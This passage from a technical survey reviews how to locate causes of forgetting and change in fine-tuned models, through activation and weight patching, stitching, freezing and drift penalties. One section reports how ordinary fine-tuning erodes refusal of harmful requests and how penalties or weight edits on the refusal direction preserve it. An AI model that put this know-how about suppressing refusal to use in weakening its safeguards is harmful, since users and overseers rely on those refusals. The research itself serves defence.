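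These figures describe single tokens at the first point in each text where the models disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. The hybrids did not write whole answers, but one token can affect whether a long answer is correct. On school mathematics problems, Zhou forced an instruction-tuned Llama model to use either its own preferred token or the base model's at the first meaningful disagreement, then let it continue alone. It answered 74.9% of the problems correctly after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's.

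### Moving single components

The four-cell test divides the model into only two parts. To look for causes in smaller parts, an investigator can copy one component's activations from one model into the other while both run on the same prompt. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, where they studied an ability that had improved. Llama-7B correctly identified the object in a given box 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82% of the time.

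They had already found the circuit of attention heads that did the task. Some heads detected the position of the right object in the prompt, others passed this position on, and a last group used it to fetch the object's name. Copying just the last group's outputs from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its performance to the fine-tuned model's level. Copying the outputs of the heads that passed on the position also improved performance greatly.

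The result shows that the whole improvement passes through the fetching heads, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the heads themselves. They come at the end of the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any improvements earlier in it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the heads were receiving better information about position.

When fine-tuning removes an ability, an investigator can copy activations between the two models in both directions. Copying a component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether that component can reproduce the loss, and copying from base to fine-tuned tests whether it can undo the loss. The two tests may give different results. If two heads do the same job and fine-tuning has disabled both, copying one disabled head's activation into the base model does little harm because the other head still works. But restoring one of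 them in the fine-tuned model may be enough to bring the ability back.

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, extended the method to all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-410M, 408 components in total. Asiaee fine-tuned separate copies on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The score was the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, including a final token that marks the end of the text. For a set S of components copied from the fine-tuned model into the base model,

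recovery(S) = (score with S copied − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score).

Asiaee ranked components by the effect of copying each alone, then copied the best ones together:

| Training data | Recovery with 5 components | With 16 components | With all 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34% | 69% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Biomedical questions | 103% | 102% | 101% |

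The last column is a necessary control because copying every component still leaves out the input embeddings and the final output step. A figure far below 100% would have meant that much of the change was in those two parts. Recovery can exceed 100% because a hybrid can score slightly better than the fine-tuned model.

These high figures are weak evidence of knowledge. The final end-of-text token accounted for 89% of the improvement on multiple-choice questions and about 60% on biomedical ones, so the models had largely learned when to stop. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 22.7% before training and 23.9% after, while chance is 25%. The biomedical model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. On mathematics, where the end token contributed only 6%, the effect was much more spread out. In a study of forgetting, averaging over all answer tokens could similarly locate the loss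 of a format instead of the loss of an ability.

The experiments also show that components with large changes are not always the important ones. In Pythia-1.4B, copying the five components chosen by individual tests recovered 94% of the improvement on biomedical questions, and copying five random ones recovered 4%. Copying the five whose activations had changed most lowered the score below the base model's by an amount equal to 71% of the improvement. Asiaee also tested the method on a small transformer in which fine-tuning had changed only three heads. When other heads had large changes but little effect on the output, copying tests identified the right heads much better than the size of the change did.

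### Double counting and the source of a change

The effects of individual components don't add up to their joint effect when one component feeds another. Asiaee gives the example of a chain u → v → z, in which v repeats u's output and z, the model's score, repeats v's. Fine-tuning changes u so that its output rises from 0 to 1, which raises v and z to 1 as well. Copying the new activation of either u or v into the base model raises the score by 1, so the individual effects sum to 2. Copying both together also raises the score by only 1, because the value copied into v overrides whatever u sends. Individual effects can therefore rank candidates, but measuring what a set of components contributes requires testing them together.

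In this chain, activation patching also attributes the full improvement to v, even though v's parameters are the same in both models. *Weight Patching* addresses this by copying a component's parameters instead of its activations, so the component computes its output from the base model's states. Copying u's new parameters into the base model raises the score by 1, while copying v's has no effect.

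For a component c and a measure of behaviour F, the weight effect is

E_w(c) = [F(base model with c's fine-tuned parameters) − F(base model)] / [F(fine-tuned model) − F(base model)],

averaged over inputs. The activation effect has the same form, with c's fine-tuned activation in place of its parameters. A component with a large activation effect and a weight effect near zero is probably passing on a change that began earlier. If both effects are large, the component's own parameters contribute. In terms of the boundary, this can separate a head that fine-tuning altered from one that fails because its input has drifted.

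*Weight Patching* studied instruction following, a behaviour that training had added. F measured how closely an internal state in the middle of the model matched a direction associated with following the instruction. The study concluded that components in early layers were the likely sources of this state, heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into a response.

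Weight patching misses a change that only matters together with another one. Suppose fine-tuning moves a feature to a new direction and teaches a later head to read that direction. Copying the head's new parameters into the base model would not help, because the base model's lower layers don't represent the feature in that direction. The test should therefore also be run in reverse, by copying the base model's parameters into the fine-tuned model. The method in *Weight Patching* also replaces only two of an attention head's four parameter matrices, because in many models several heads share the other two. It would not detect a change in the shared matrices.

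The copying tests can find components through which an effect flows, but they don't identify which parameters to train to restore a lost ability. Asiaee trained small adapters, which add a few trainable parameters, in selected layers of the original Pythia-410M. On school mathematics, layers chosen by the copying tests for heads gave slightly worse results than layers chosen at random, and adapters in all layers did best. On the other two tasks, the differences between chosen and random layers were smaller than the variation between training runs.

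### When the expected feature is not the cause

A visible change in the representation may have little to do with the change in performance. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B to count forward through the calendar, for example to name the month four months after June. Most of the questions involved much longer intervals. The base model answered 36.3% of them all correctly, and an adapter trained on correct answers raised this to 71.9%.

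Llama represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3 and 13 fall on the same point. Training made these circles more regular, which appeared to explain the better answers. Todd and colleagues then trained a second adapter solely to make the circles for the starting month and the interval more regular, without showing it any correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, which seemed to confirm the explanation.

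Copying the cleaner circles from a fine-tuned model into the base model barely improved accuracy. At layer 18, the researchers replaced the base model's values in the 14 dimensions that contained these circles with the fine-tuned model's values. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, and replacing 14 random dimensions did no better.

Todd and colleagues then compared the two models' states at the same layer over all the questions and found the directions along which they differed most. Copying the second adapter's model along these directions had a very different effect:

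| What they copied into the base model at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| The circles for the month and the interval | 37.3% |
| The 16 directions with the largest differences | 68.9% |
| The 64 directions with the largest differences | 73.0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% |

The adapters were in layers 3 and 4, so both models had identical layers above layer 18, and the improvement had to reach those layers through the representation. Most of it did so outside the circles. The 16 directions mainly encoded the sum of the month's number and the interval. When the researchers replaced each question's values along these directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%, compared with 22.2% when they used the average for all questions with the same interval. Making the month and the interval clearer had apparently led the model to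 compute a clearer sum elsewhere in the state.

The same thing happened in a second task, where the model had to break lines of text at a fixed width. Training reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 or 7.3, depending on the method, but copying the expected feature into the base model reduced it only to 12.9.

Both tasks involve gains in performance, but the same mistake is just as easy to make with a loss. Suppose a feature of the old task has rotated, and rotating it back doesn't restore performance. This suggests that the feature's rotation alone doesn't explain the loss, but other changes in the representation still might. Before attributing the loss to the circuit that reads the representation, the investigator should copy over the original model's whole state, or at least the directions in which the two models differ most.

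### Learned stitching layers

A plain swap fails if the two models encode the same information in different forms. Stitching can get round this with a trainable layer T that translates one model's states for the other's upper layers. With the notation used earlier, joining the fine-tuned model's lower layers h₁ to the base model's upper layers g₀ gives

stitched output = g₀(T(h₁(x))).

Only T is trained, and it is usually a linear map plus a constant. If the plain swap fails and the stitched model succeeds, the old information may survive in a new form, or T may have been trained to do part of the task itself.

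Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report the extreme case in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They took the lower layers of a network that had only ever seen plain patches of ten colours and connected them to the upper layers of one that recognised handwritten digits in greyscale pictures, using a stitching layer trained to match each colour to a digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy on the colour patches, compared with 99% for the original network on digits. Even clusters of random numbers worked in place of the lower layers' output, because the stitching layer only had to send each cluster to a region that the upper layers already assigned to one class.

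Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, attributed such failures to training T on the task's labels, which lets it produce any state that leads to the right answer, including states the upper layers never normally receive. In a test on small image classifiers, they stitched every layer of a network to every other layer of the same network. A sound measure of similarity should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Stitching with labels did this for 64% of the layers in one type of network and 24% in the other.

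Their alternative, direct matching, never failed this test. It uses no labels and fits T to reproduce the state that the receiving model would have had for the same input, much as Filus and colleagues did when they translated the new representation back into the old one. Direct matching guards against a stitching layer that simply learns the answers, but it can fail for reasons other than missing information, so a failed stitch is weak evidence that the information is gone. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, joined large image models and found that a tiny mismatch at the join could grow into a large one by the last layer, especially when the join was in an early layer. They had more success matching the receiving model's final states, which also requires no labels.

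If the stitching layer learns from labels, the investigator needs to know how much it can achieve alone. Mai and colleagues therefore inserted the same kind of trainable layer into each model separately. On satellite images, a linear classifier on top of the image model DINOv2 was 46.7% accurate. Inserting a trainable layer near the top of DINOv2 raised accuracy to 69.9%, and joining DINOv2's lower layers to another model at the same point gave 71.8%. Most of the apparent benefit of stitching therefore came from the extra layer and its training.

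The equivalent control for forgetting is to insert the stitching layer into both the base model and the fine-tuned model and train it on the same old-task examples. If the fine-tuned model with its own upper layers recovers as well as the stitched model, the recovery is not evidence that those upper layers are at fault. A further control is to stitch in the lower layers of a model that never had the ability. If this also restores the ability, the stitching layer, or features common to any such model, can explain the result.

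Even a stitch that passes these controls shows only whether the upper layers can use a state. It does not show whether the two models group the same inputs together, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out. Two models that rely on different cues may look alike on examples where the cues always agree, so the test set should include examples where the cues disagree.

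### States the receiving layers never met in training

Hybrids without a stitching layer can also produce unfamiliar states. The base model's upper layers never received the fine-tuned model's states during training, so a drop in accuracy may reflect this mismatch more than the cause of the forgetting. Accuracy can be misleadingly high too, if an unusual state activates a route to the answer that neither model normally uses.

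Unfamiliarity can distort the four-cell test. The interaction is the two original models' combined score minus the two hybrids' combined score, so any general penalty for being a hybrid increases it and looks like adaptation. If each hybrid in the worked example loses 5 points only because its layers did not train together, then without this penalty their accuracies would be 65% and 90%, and the interaction would be +5 instead of +15.

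To estimate the penalty, the investigator can test the hybrids on tasks that both original models still do well. If accuracy stays high on those tasks and falls only on the old task, a general mismatch probably isn't the cause. A second control uses another model, fine-tuned from the same base on data that didn't hurt its performance on the old task. Hybrids of that model and the base model should also do well on the old task. OpenMath2's late layers worked as well on the base model's states as on OpenMath2's own, so exchanging layers does not always disrupt the computation.

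To control for the size of the change in the states as well, the investigator can add a random change of the same size to the base model's states and see whether accuracy drops as far. In one of Zhou's checks, scrambling the direction of the changes while keeping their size produced 0.31 times the original effect. Zhou also found that rotating one model's states to line up with the other's hardly altered the interaction.

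## Repeating the fine-tuning with the representation held fixed

Swapping layers between two finished models shows what each part does after training, but not what would have happened if one part had never changed. To test that, an investigator can rerun the fine-tuning from the base model on the same data while holding the representation at the boundary fixed. If drift caused the forgetting, the rerun model should still perform the old task. If it forgets anyway, changes in the layers that read the representation can cause forgetting without any drift.

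Neither result fully explains the original run, because the repeated run produces a different reader. With the representation fixed, all the learning has to happen in the reader, which may change more than it did the first time. Even if the loss disappears, drift may not be its only cause. In the earlier example, the two changes together lowered accuracy from 90% to 60%, although each change alone lowered it by only 5 points. If the reader changed in the same way in both runs, preventing the drift would avoid 25 of the 30 points of loss, but so would preventing the change in the reader.

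### Three ways to hold the representation in place

Freezing the input embeddings and all layers below the boundary keeps the representation identical to the base model's on every input, old or new. Zheng and colleagues did this for the lowest few layers in their Freeze remedy. The frozen layers can't learn anything for the new task, however. In models that use a single matrix for both the input embeddings and the final output step, freezing the embeddings also freezes that step, which is part of the reader.

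A penalty is less restrictive. All the weights can move, but the training loss rises when the representation of old inputs moves:

loss = new-task loss + λ · mean ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² / mean ‖h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the representation in the model under training, h₀(x) is the base model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The means are over a sample of old-task inputs, so the lower layers can still change how they encode new inputs.

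This method only approximates a fixed representation, because it measures distance without regard to what the reader uses. In the earlier example of two independent features, one with 100 times the variance of the other, erasing the smaller feature would raise the ratio in the formula from zero to only about 0.01, even if the old task depended on that feature. The investigator should measure the remaining drift on old inputs that the penalty didn't include, and test the base model's probe on those inputs.

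The narrowest method protects one direction or a small subspace. If the columns of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected directions, then P = BBᵀ projects an activation onto them, and

loss = new-task loss + λ · mean ‖P(h(x) − h₀(x))‖².

For a single direction r, the penalty is the squared change in r·h(x), so the representation can drift freely at right angles to r. If the model can still do the old task, the result is more specific than with freezing, because most of the representation was free to change. If it can't, the result is less informative, because the task may rely on directions that the penalty left out.

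### Frozen features and a badly initialised final layer

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an influential comparison of frozen and trainable representations in image classification. The researchers gave pretrained networks a new final layer and trained either that layer alone or the whole network. They then tested the networks on images like those in the training data and on images of a different kind. In one case, they trained on satellite images of North America and also tested on images of Africa and Europe.

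| What they trained | Accuracy on similar pictures | Accuracy on different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Final layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

These figures measure how well a newly learned ability carries over to unfamiliar pictures, not the loss of an old task, but the explanation for them also matters for forgetting. A new final layer usually starts with random weights, so its first errors are large. Training reduces these errors by changing the final layer and the features at the same time, and it changes the features mainly for the kinds of input in the training data.

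Suppose, for example, that an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The pretrained network encodes the input as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1, and the final layer multiplies the result by v, which starts at zero. In the training data x₂ is always zero. If training changes only v, it ends at 1 and the network is right on every input. If training changes all three weights in very small steps, it ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, where their product is 1 and the training error is zero. But b₂ is still 1, so the network's output is x₁ + 0.79x₂.

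An input that contains only x₂ has the same representation as before fine-tuning. The network gets it wrong because the final layer adapted to drift in the representations of other inputs. Freezing the features would prevent this error, but a penalty on changes to the representation of x₂ would not, since that representation did not change. So if freezing prevents a drop in performance and a penalty on old inputs doesn't, the later layers may have adapted to drift in the representations of the new inputs.

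In one of the real networks, Kumar and colleagues found that the features of similar pictures moved an average distance of 0.0188 and those of different pictures 0.0167. The difference is small but in the direction they predicted. Training the final layer first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across all the networks, this procedure gave slightly higher accuracy on similar pictures than ordinary fine-tuning, so its advantage of almost 10 points on different pictures didn't come from learning less.

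Freezing the pretrained features helps only if they are good. With a weaker pretrained network, training every layer gave higher accuracy than training only the final layer, both on pictures similar to the fine-tuning data (96% against 92%) and on different ones (71% against 66%).

Fine-tuning a language model usually starts from its existing output layer, so this problem should be milder for language models. It can return if the investigator adds a new classification layer. The investigator should then train that layer on the frozen features first, and start both the frozen and the ordinary run from the trained layer.

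### Protecting the refusal direction

Fine-tuning often makes language models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless, so the refusal experiments study a behaviour that models lose. To find the refusal direction, researchers subtract a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones. Earlier work found that strengthening this direction makes a model refuse and removing it suppresses refusals.

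Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general conversations. They re-estimated the refusal direction at several points in training and found that it had turned in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data, though they show the size of the drift only in charts. They then added a penalty on the absolute change in r·h(x), instead of its square, at every layer. They applied the penalty to the new training data, so they needed no old inputs.

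A light penalty throughout training preserved some refusals, while a strong one preserved more but reduced the gain on the new task. To address this tradeoff, another schedule applied a strong penalty for the first passes (about four for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2), followed by ordinary training. Each table cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, then its accuracy on the new reasoning task.

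| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% / 42% | 6% / 74% | 19% / 63% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% / 66% | 71% / 77% | 69% / 75% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% / 66% | 63% / 76% | 36% / 75% |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20% / 66% | 38% / 77% | 34% / 76% |

The light penalty prevented 59% of the loss in Llama 2, 65% in Qwen2 and only 13% in Llama 3. New-task accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case, so the protected models did not keep their refusals by learning less. When Du and colleagues applied the light penalty to the last layer alone, the share of requests not refused was 48% in Llama 2, 70% in Llama 3 and 46% in Qwen2, so protecting the earlier layers mattered.

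However, penalising every layer does not separate the representation from the reader, because wherever the boundary lies, some of the penalised layers are above it and belong to the reader. The experiment supports the claim that changes along the refusal direction contribute to the loss, but not the claim that these changes begin below any particular layer.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report the drift in numbers. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained small modules that edit its internal states at chosen layers. Their penalty applies to the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace, a few directions taken from the base model:

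loss = new-task loss + λ · Σ mean ‖P(edited state − state before the edit)‖²,

where the sum runs over the edited layers. An edit can still affect the refusal subspace in later layers, because the layers in between process the edited state.

Their measure of drift compares the base model's refusal subspace with one estimated again after training. It is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the two, so it is 0 if they coincide. For a single direction, a drift of 0.31 would be a rotation of about 46 degrees, and a drift of 0.11 about 27 degrees. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 7% of harmful requests. After training with penalties of different strengths, the results were as follows:

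| λ | Drift | Harmful requests that succeeded | Score on useful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

These rows are stronger evidence than a single comparison, because they differ only in λ and the loss of refusals shrinks steadily as the drift does. At λ = 0.05, the penalty prevented 24 of the 34 points of lost safety and lowered the score on useful tasks by half a point. At λ = 0.5, it prevented the whole loss and lowered that score by 3.2 points.

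Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned the model on harmless mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. After training with LoRA, a common method that adds a small number of trainable weights, 33–40% of harmful requests succeeded. With RefusalGuard, 3.5–5.5% succeeded, and accuracy on the new tasks was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower than with LoRA. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty less well, because LoRA also changes how the model's own layers compute, while RefusalGuard edits their states. The results also omit the model's accuracy on these tasks before training, so we can't tell what share of the gain was lost. If mathematics training had raised accuracy from 76% to 81%, a shortfall of 1.7 points would be a third of the gain.

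Neither study reports what happens when training protects directions unrelated to refusal. A random direction would be a weak control, because fine-tuning barely moves the activations along most directions, so a penalty there would restrict almost nothing. A better control would have no known connection with refusal, but ordinary fine-tuning would move the activations as far along it as along the refusal direction. If protecting it preserves refusals equally well, the benefit comes from restricting training in general.

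### Restoring the direction after training

An investigator who can't repeat the training can try to restore the direction in the finished model. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did this in five public models that other developers had fine-tuned on medicine, law or finance. They edited the weights of selected layers so that a component's output h becomes

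h′ = h + α (r·Πh) r,

where r is the base model's refusal direction, Π projects onto the directions most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength. The edit amplifies whatever refusal signal is present in those directions, so it should affect harmless requests less.

Harmful requests in each model's own field succeeded 5–12% of the time, down from 8–72%. Accuracy on questions in that field changed by at most about 3 points. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by no more than 1.3 points.

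Chhabra and colleagues then looked for the source of the loss in the medical version of Llama 2. At layer 13, where they made the edit, the attention and feed-forward outputs contained about a quarter less of the refusal direction than in the base model. Differences in that layer's own weights explained almost none of this, because the signal arriving from earlier layers was already weaker. If the boundary between representation and circuit is drawn just below layer 13, this is representation drift.

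The repair worked even though the weights it changed had not caused the loss, so an edit can restore an ability in a different place from where it was lost. The layers above could evidently still use the base model's direction. In a preliminary test on the same model, strengthening that direction reduced successful requests on the hardest benchmark from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the direction estimated from the fine-tuned model reduced them only to 25%.

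### Drift without forgetting

Preventing drift doesn't always help the old task, because a representation can drift without causing forgetting. The replay experiments by Si and Qin, described earlier, show this. In their image classifier, the drift largely preserved how the pictures were arranged relative to one another. After the last of 20 tasks, the CKA with the original representation was still 0.68–0.80 in the last three of the network's four stages, although the activations for individual pictures had changed much more.

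Adding a drift penalty to replay impaired later learning without helping the first task. Replay had already protected that task, so the penalty had little forgetting left to prevent. The result therefore does not show that drift is harmless in a model that has forgotten something. To diagnose a loss, the investigator has to add the penalty to the training that caused it, without adding replay.

Replay can also protect old tasks in a language model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a transformer with 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. Mixing in old-task examples generated by a frozen copy of the model reduced the forgetting. This method does not directly constrain the representation, so a model can keep an old task without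 any measure to prevent drift.

### Comparing runs at equal new-task performance

A model with frozen layers may forget less only because it learned less. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) therefore compares training methods over a range of settings, plotting how much each run learned against how much it forgot. In the refusal experiments, comparing new-task accuracy between the unpenalised and penalised runs similarly shows how much the protection reduced learning.

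Two fine-tuning runs can learn a new task almost equally well but differ widely in how much they forget. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The run with the gentler combination scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task, or one question out of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance across a set of other abilities. Both runs used ordinary supervised fine-tuning with no frozen layers.

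The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes LoRA as reducing forgetting but hurting performance on the new task. According to *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), an earlier result that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" depended on testing each method only at the learning rate that was best for the new task. Across a range of learning rates, some fully fine-tuned model always learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

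The remedy is to save the ordinary and frozen runs at many points and compare them where they have learned the new task equally well. In a constructed example, the base model scores 90% on the old task and 40% on the new one. The ordinary run ends at 80% on the new task and the frozen run at 70%.

| New-task accuracy | Old task, ordinary run | Old task, lower layers frozen | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
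| 40% (start) | 90% | 90% | – |
| 60% | 84% | 85% | 1 of 6 points |
| 70% | 76% | 82% | 6 of 14 points |
| 80% | 60% | not reached | unknown |

At 70% on the new task, freezing prevented 6 of the 14 lost points, or 43% of the forgetting. Comparing the two finished models gives 22 of 30 points, or 73%, but that includes the 16 points the ordinary run lost while improving from 70% to 80%, and the experiment can't show whether drift caused that part of the loss. To get the protected model to 80%, the investigator could train it for longer, place the boundary lower so that more layers can learn, or replace freezing with a penalty. If it still doesn't reach 80%, the conclusion applies only up to 70%.

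Both runs should otherwise use the settings that produced the original drop in performance, since the aim is to explain that drop. A third run with no frozen layers and a lower learning rate is a useful control. If it does as well on the old task as the frozen run at the same new-task accuracy, gentler training may explain the benefit of freezing. A lower learning rate may also reduce drift, though, so this result would not rule out drift as the cause. The investigator should therefore measure how much the representation drifts in each run.

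Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how far their outputs have moved from the base model's. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured this distance as the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task, which is zero when both give every continuation the same probability. In language models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. The earlier comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning found the opposite pattern, with less forgetting in the model whose outputs had moved further, so measuring the distance is not a reliable substitute for testing the old task. Recording it for each run is still useful. If the frozen and ordinary runs match in both accuracy and output distance but differ in forgetting, the difference is less likely to be explained by a smaller overall change in behaviour on the new task.

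## Repeating the fine-tuning with parts of the circuit frozen

Freezing the lower layers tests whether forgetting depends on drift. To test whether it depends on changes in the circuit itself, an investigator can repeat the fine-tuning with some of the circuit's weights frozen. The frozen part can be the whole reader above the boundary, a few attention heads or feed-forward blocks, or the output embeddings (the vectors that the model compares with its final state to score each possible next token). The investigator can also train only the circuit and freeze everything else. If the model loses the old task in an ordinary run but keeps it when one part is frozen, the loss depended on changes to that part's weights.

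### What freezing a component holds constant

Freezing a component's weights doesn't keep its behaviour constant, because training the components before it can still change its inputs. Later components can also start to use its output differently. To keep the frozen component's behaviour constant, the investigator would have to freeze all the layers before it too, or penalise changes in its output on old-task inputs.

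An investigator can also freeze only part of a component. An attention head has query and key weights, which determine where it attends, and value and output weights, which determine what it copies from there. For a simplified kind of attention, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that training only the value weights can improve answers to prompts without worked examples while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

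The choice of weights also mattered in the biography experiments, where recall of old facts collapsed. After fine-tuning one of their small transformers, Palit and colleagues restored the original weights one group at a time. When recall was lowest, the feed-forward weights accounted for 46% of the common shift behind the collapse, the value and output weights for 47%, and the query and key weights for only 3%. Freezing the query and key weights alone would probably have prevented little of the collapse.

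Freezing one part can also make the others change more. In *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018) divided translation models into five components and adapted them to patent texts, freezing either one component or all but one. For German and Russian, freezing any single component lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by at most 0.9 points. Training only the German encoder, which processes the source sentence, raised the score by 20.1 points, 3.8 less than training everything. The encoder's weights moved more than five times as far as they did when the whole model was trained. These experiments measured learning, not forgetting, but they show that a small effect from freezing one component is weak evidence that its changes didn't matter when the whole model was trained.

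Gu and Feng (2020) ran the same pair of experiments in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*. Freezing any single part of the encoder or decoder again made little difference, but freezing the output layer reduced forgetting without hurting translation in the new field. Training only the feed-forward layers let the model adapt well but made it more prone to forgetting.

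### Causal share

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in language models to specific rows of the output embeddings. They measured forgetting as the average increase in loss on text from old domains, where loss is the negative log-probability of the right next token, in units called nats. For a group of parameters,

causal share = 1 − (forgetting with the group frozen) / (forgetting in the ordinary run).

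If freezing a group reduces forgetting from 0.6 to 0.4 nats, the group's causal share is 33%. A negative share means that freezing the group increased forgetting.

They trained six models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting on English text and code. They divided each model into three parts, the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the body (everything in between), and split each part into three bands by the typical size of the parameters' gradients. They then repeated the training, freezing one band of one part at a time.

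Freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51% in the five models that trained stably, and none of them learned less Korean. Most of these parameters belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the Korean text. Freezing the smallest-gradient parameters in the input embeddings changed forgetting by at most 1.5%, and freezing those in the model body changed it by at most 2.7%.

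This comparison is uneven, because the band contains 74–86% of the output embeddings but at most 1.4% of the body. Han and colleagues therefore also froze equal numbers of parameters in each part, starting with those that had the smallest gradients:

| Model | Parameters frozen | Share of output embeddings | Share of input embeddings | Share of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 39 million | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
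| Pythia-1.4B | 81 million | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48 million | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 177 million | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 110 million | 51.0% | – | 12.3% |

Qwen uses a single matrix for its input and output embeddings, so its 51% can't be attributed to the reader alone.

These controls leave out the body parameters with the largest gradients, so they don't show that the body is unimportant. In four of the five models, freezing one of the body's higher bands removed more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings, but it also reduced learning by 9–41%, and the bands were usually much larger than the output embeddings. In OLMo, however, freezing about 93 million of the body's most active parameters removed 25.5% of the forgetting and reduced learning by only 1%. The body therefore contributes to forgetting too, and the output embeddings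 stand out mainly because freezing them consistently caused no loss of learning.

Another control shows that which parameters are frozen can affect learning more than forgetting. In Qwen, with a little replay, freezing a random 96.6% of the output embeddings reduced forgetting by 66.4% and learning by 4.4%. Freezing the same number, but choosing the embeddings of the rarest tokens, reduced forgetting by 68.2% and learning by 0.2%.

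### Why the embeddings of absent tokens move

The explanation lies in how the loss and the optimiser interact. If h is the model's final state, p_t the probability it gives to token t, and w_t that token's output embedding, the gradient of the loss is

∂loss/∂w_t = (p_t − 1)h if t is the right token, and p_t h if it isn't.

A token that never appears in the new text is never the right answer, so the loss pushes its embedding away from the current state at every position. Each push is tiny because p_t is tiny, but the pushes point in similar directions.

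Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, largely removes the difference between small and large gradients. Apart from a weight-decay term, each parameter changes by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, and ε a small constant. If a parameter's gradient is steady, m and √v are about equal in size, so the parameter moves by nearly η however small the gradient is. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ produces 99% of a full step, about as much as a gradient a thousand times larger. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the smaller gradient produces 1% of a full step and the larger one 91%.

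This effect doesn't apply to input embeddings because the model uses a token's input embedding only when that token appears. In the five models with separate input and output embeddings, 35–51% of the input-embedding parameters never received a gradient.

Han and colleagues tested the explanation by raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. In seven stable models with up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39–68% of the forgetting. It generally preserved learning, although results for Pythia-410M varied widely between runs. In a separate experiment, Pythia-6.9B learned mathematics with a little replay, and its average accuracy on five older tasks fell by 3.2 points with the default ε and by 0.5 points with a higher one.

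The output embeddings lie above any boundary between the representation and the layers that read it. In models with separate input and output embeddings, changing the output embeddings can therefore alter how the representation is read without any drift in the representation itself. The evidence comes from preventing this change during training, since attempts to undo it afterwards recovered very little.

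### How the location depends on the training data

The output embeddings matter less when the new data use familiar words. Han and colleagues compared Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, with KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. Each cell gives the share of forgetting removed, followed by the change in learning:

| Intervention | Pythia-410M, English | Pythia-410M, Korean | Pythia-1.4B, English | Pythia-1.4B, Korean |
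|---|---|---|---|---|
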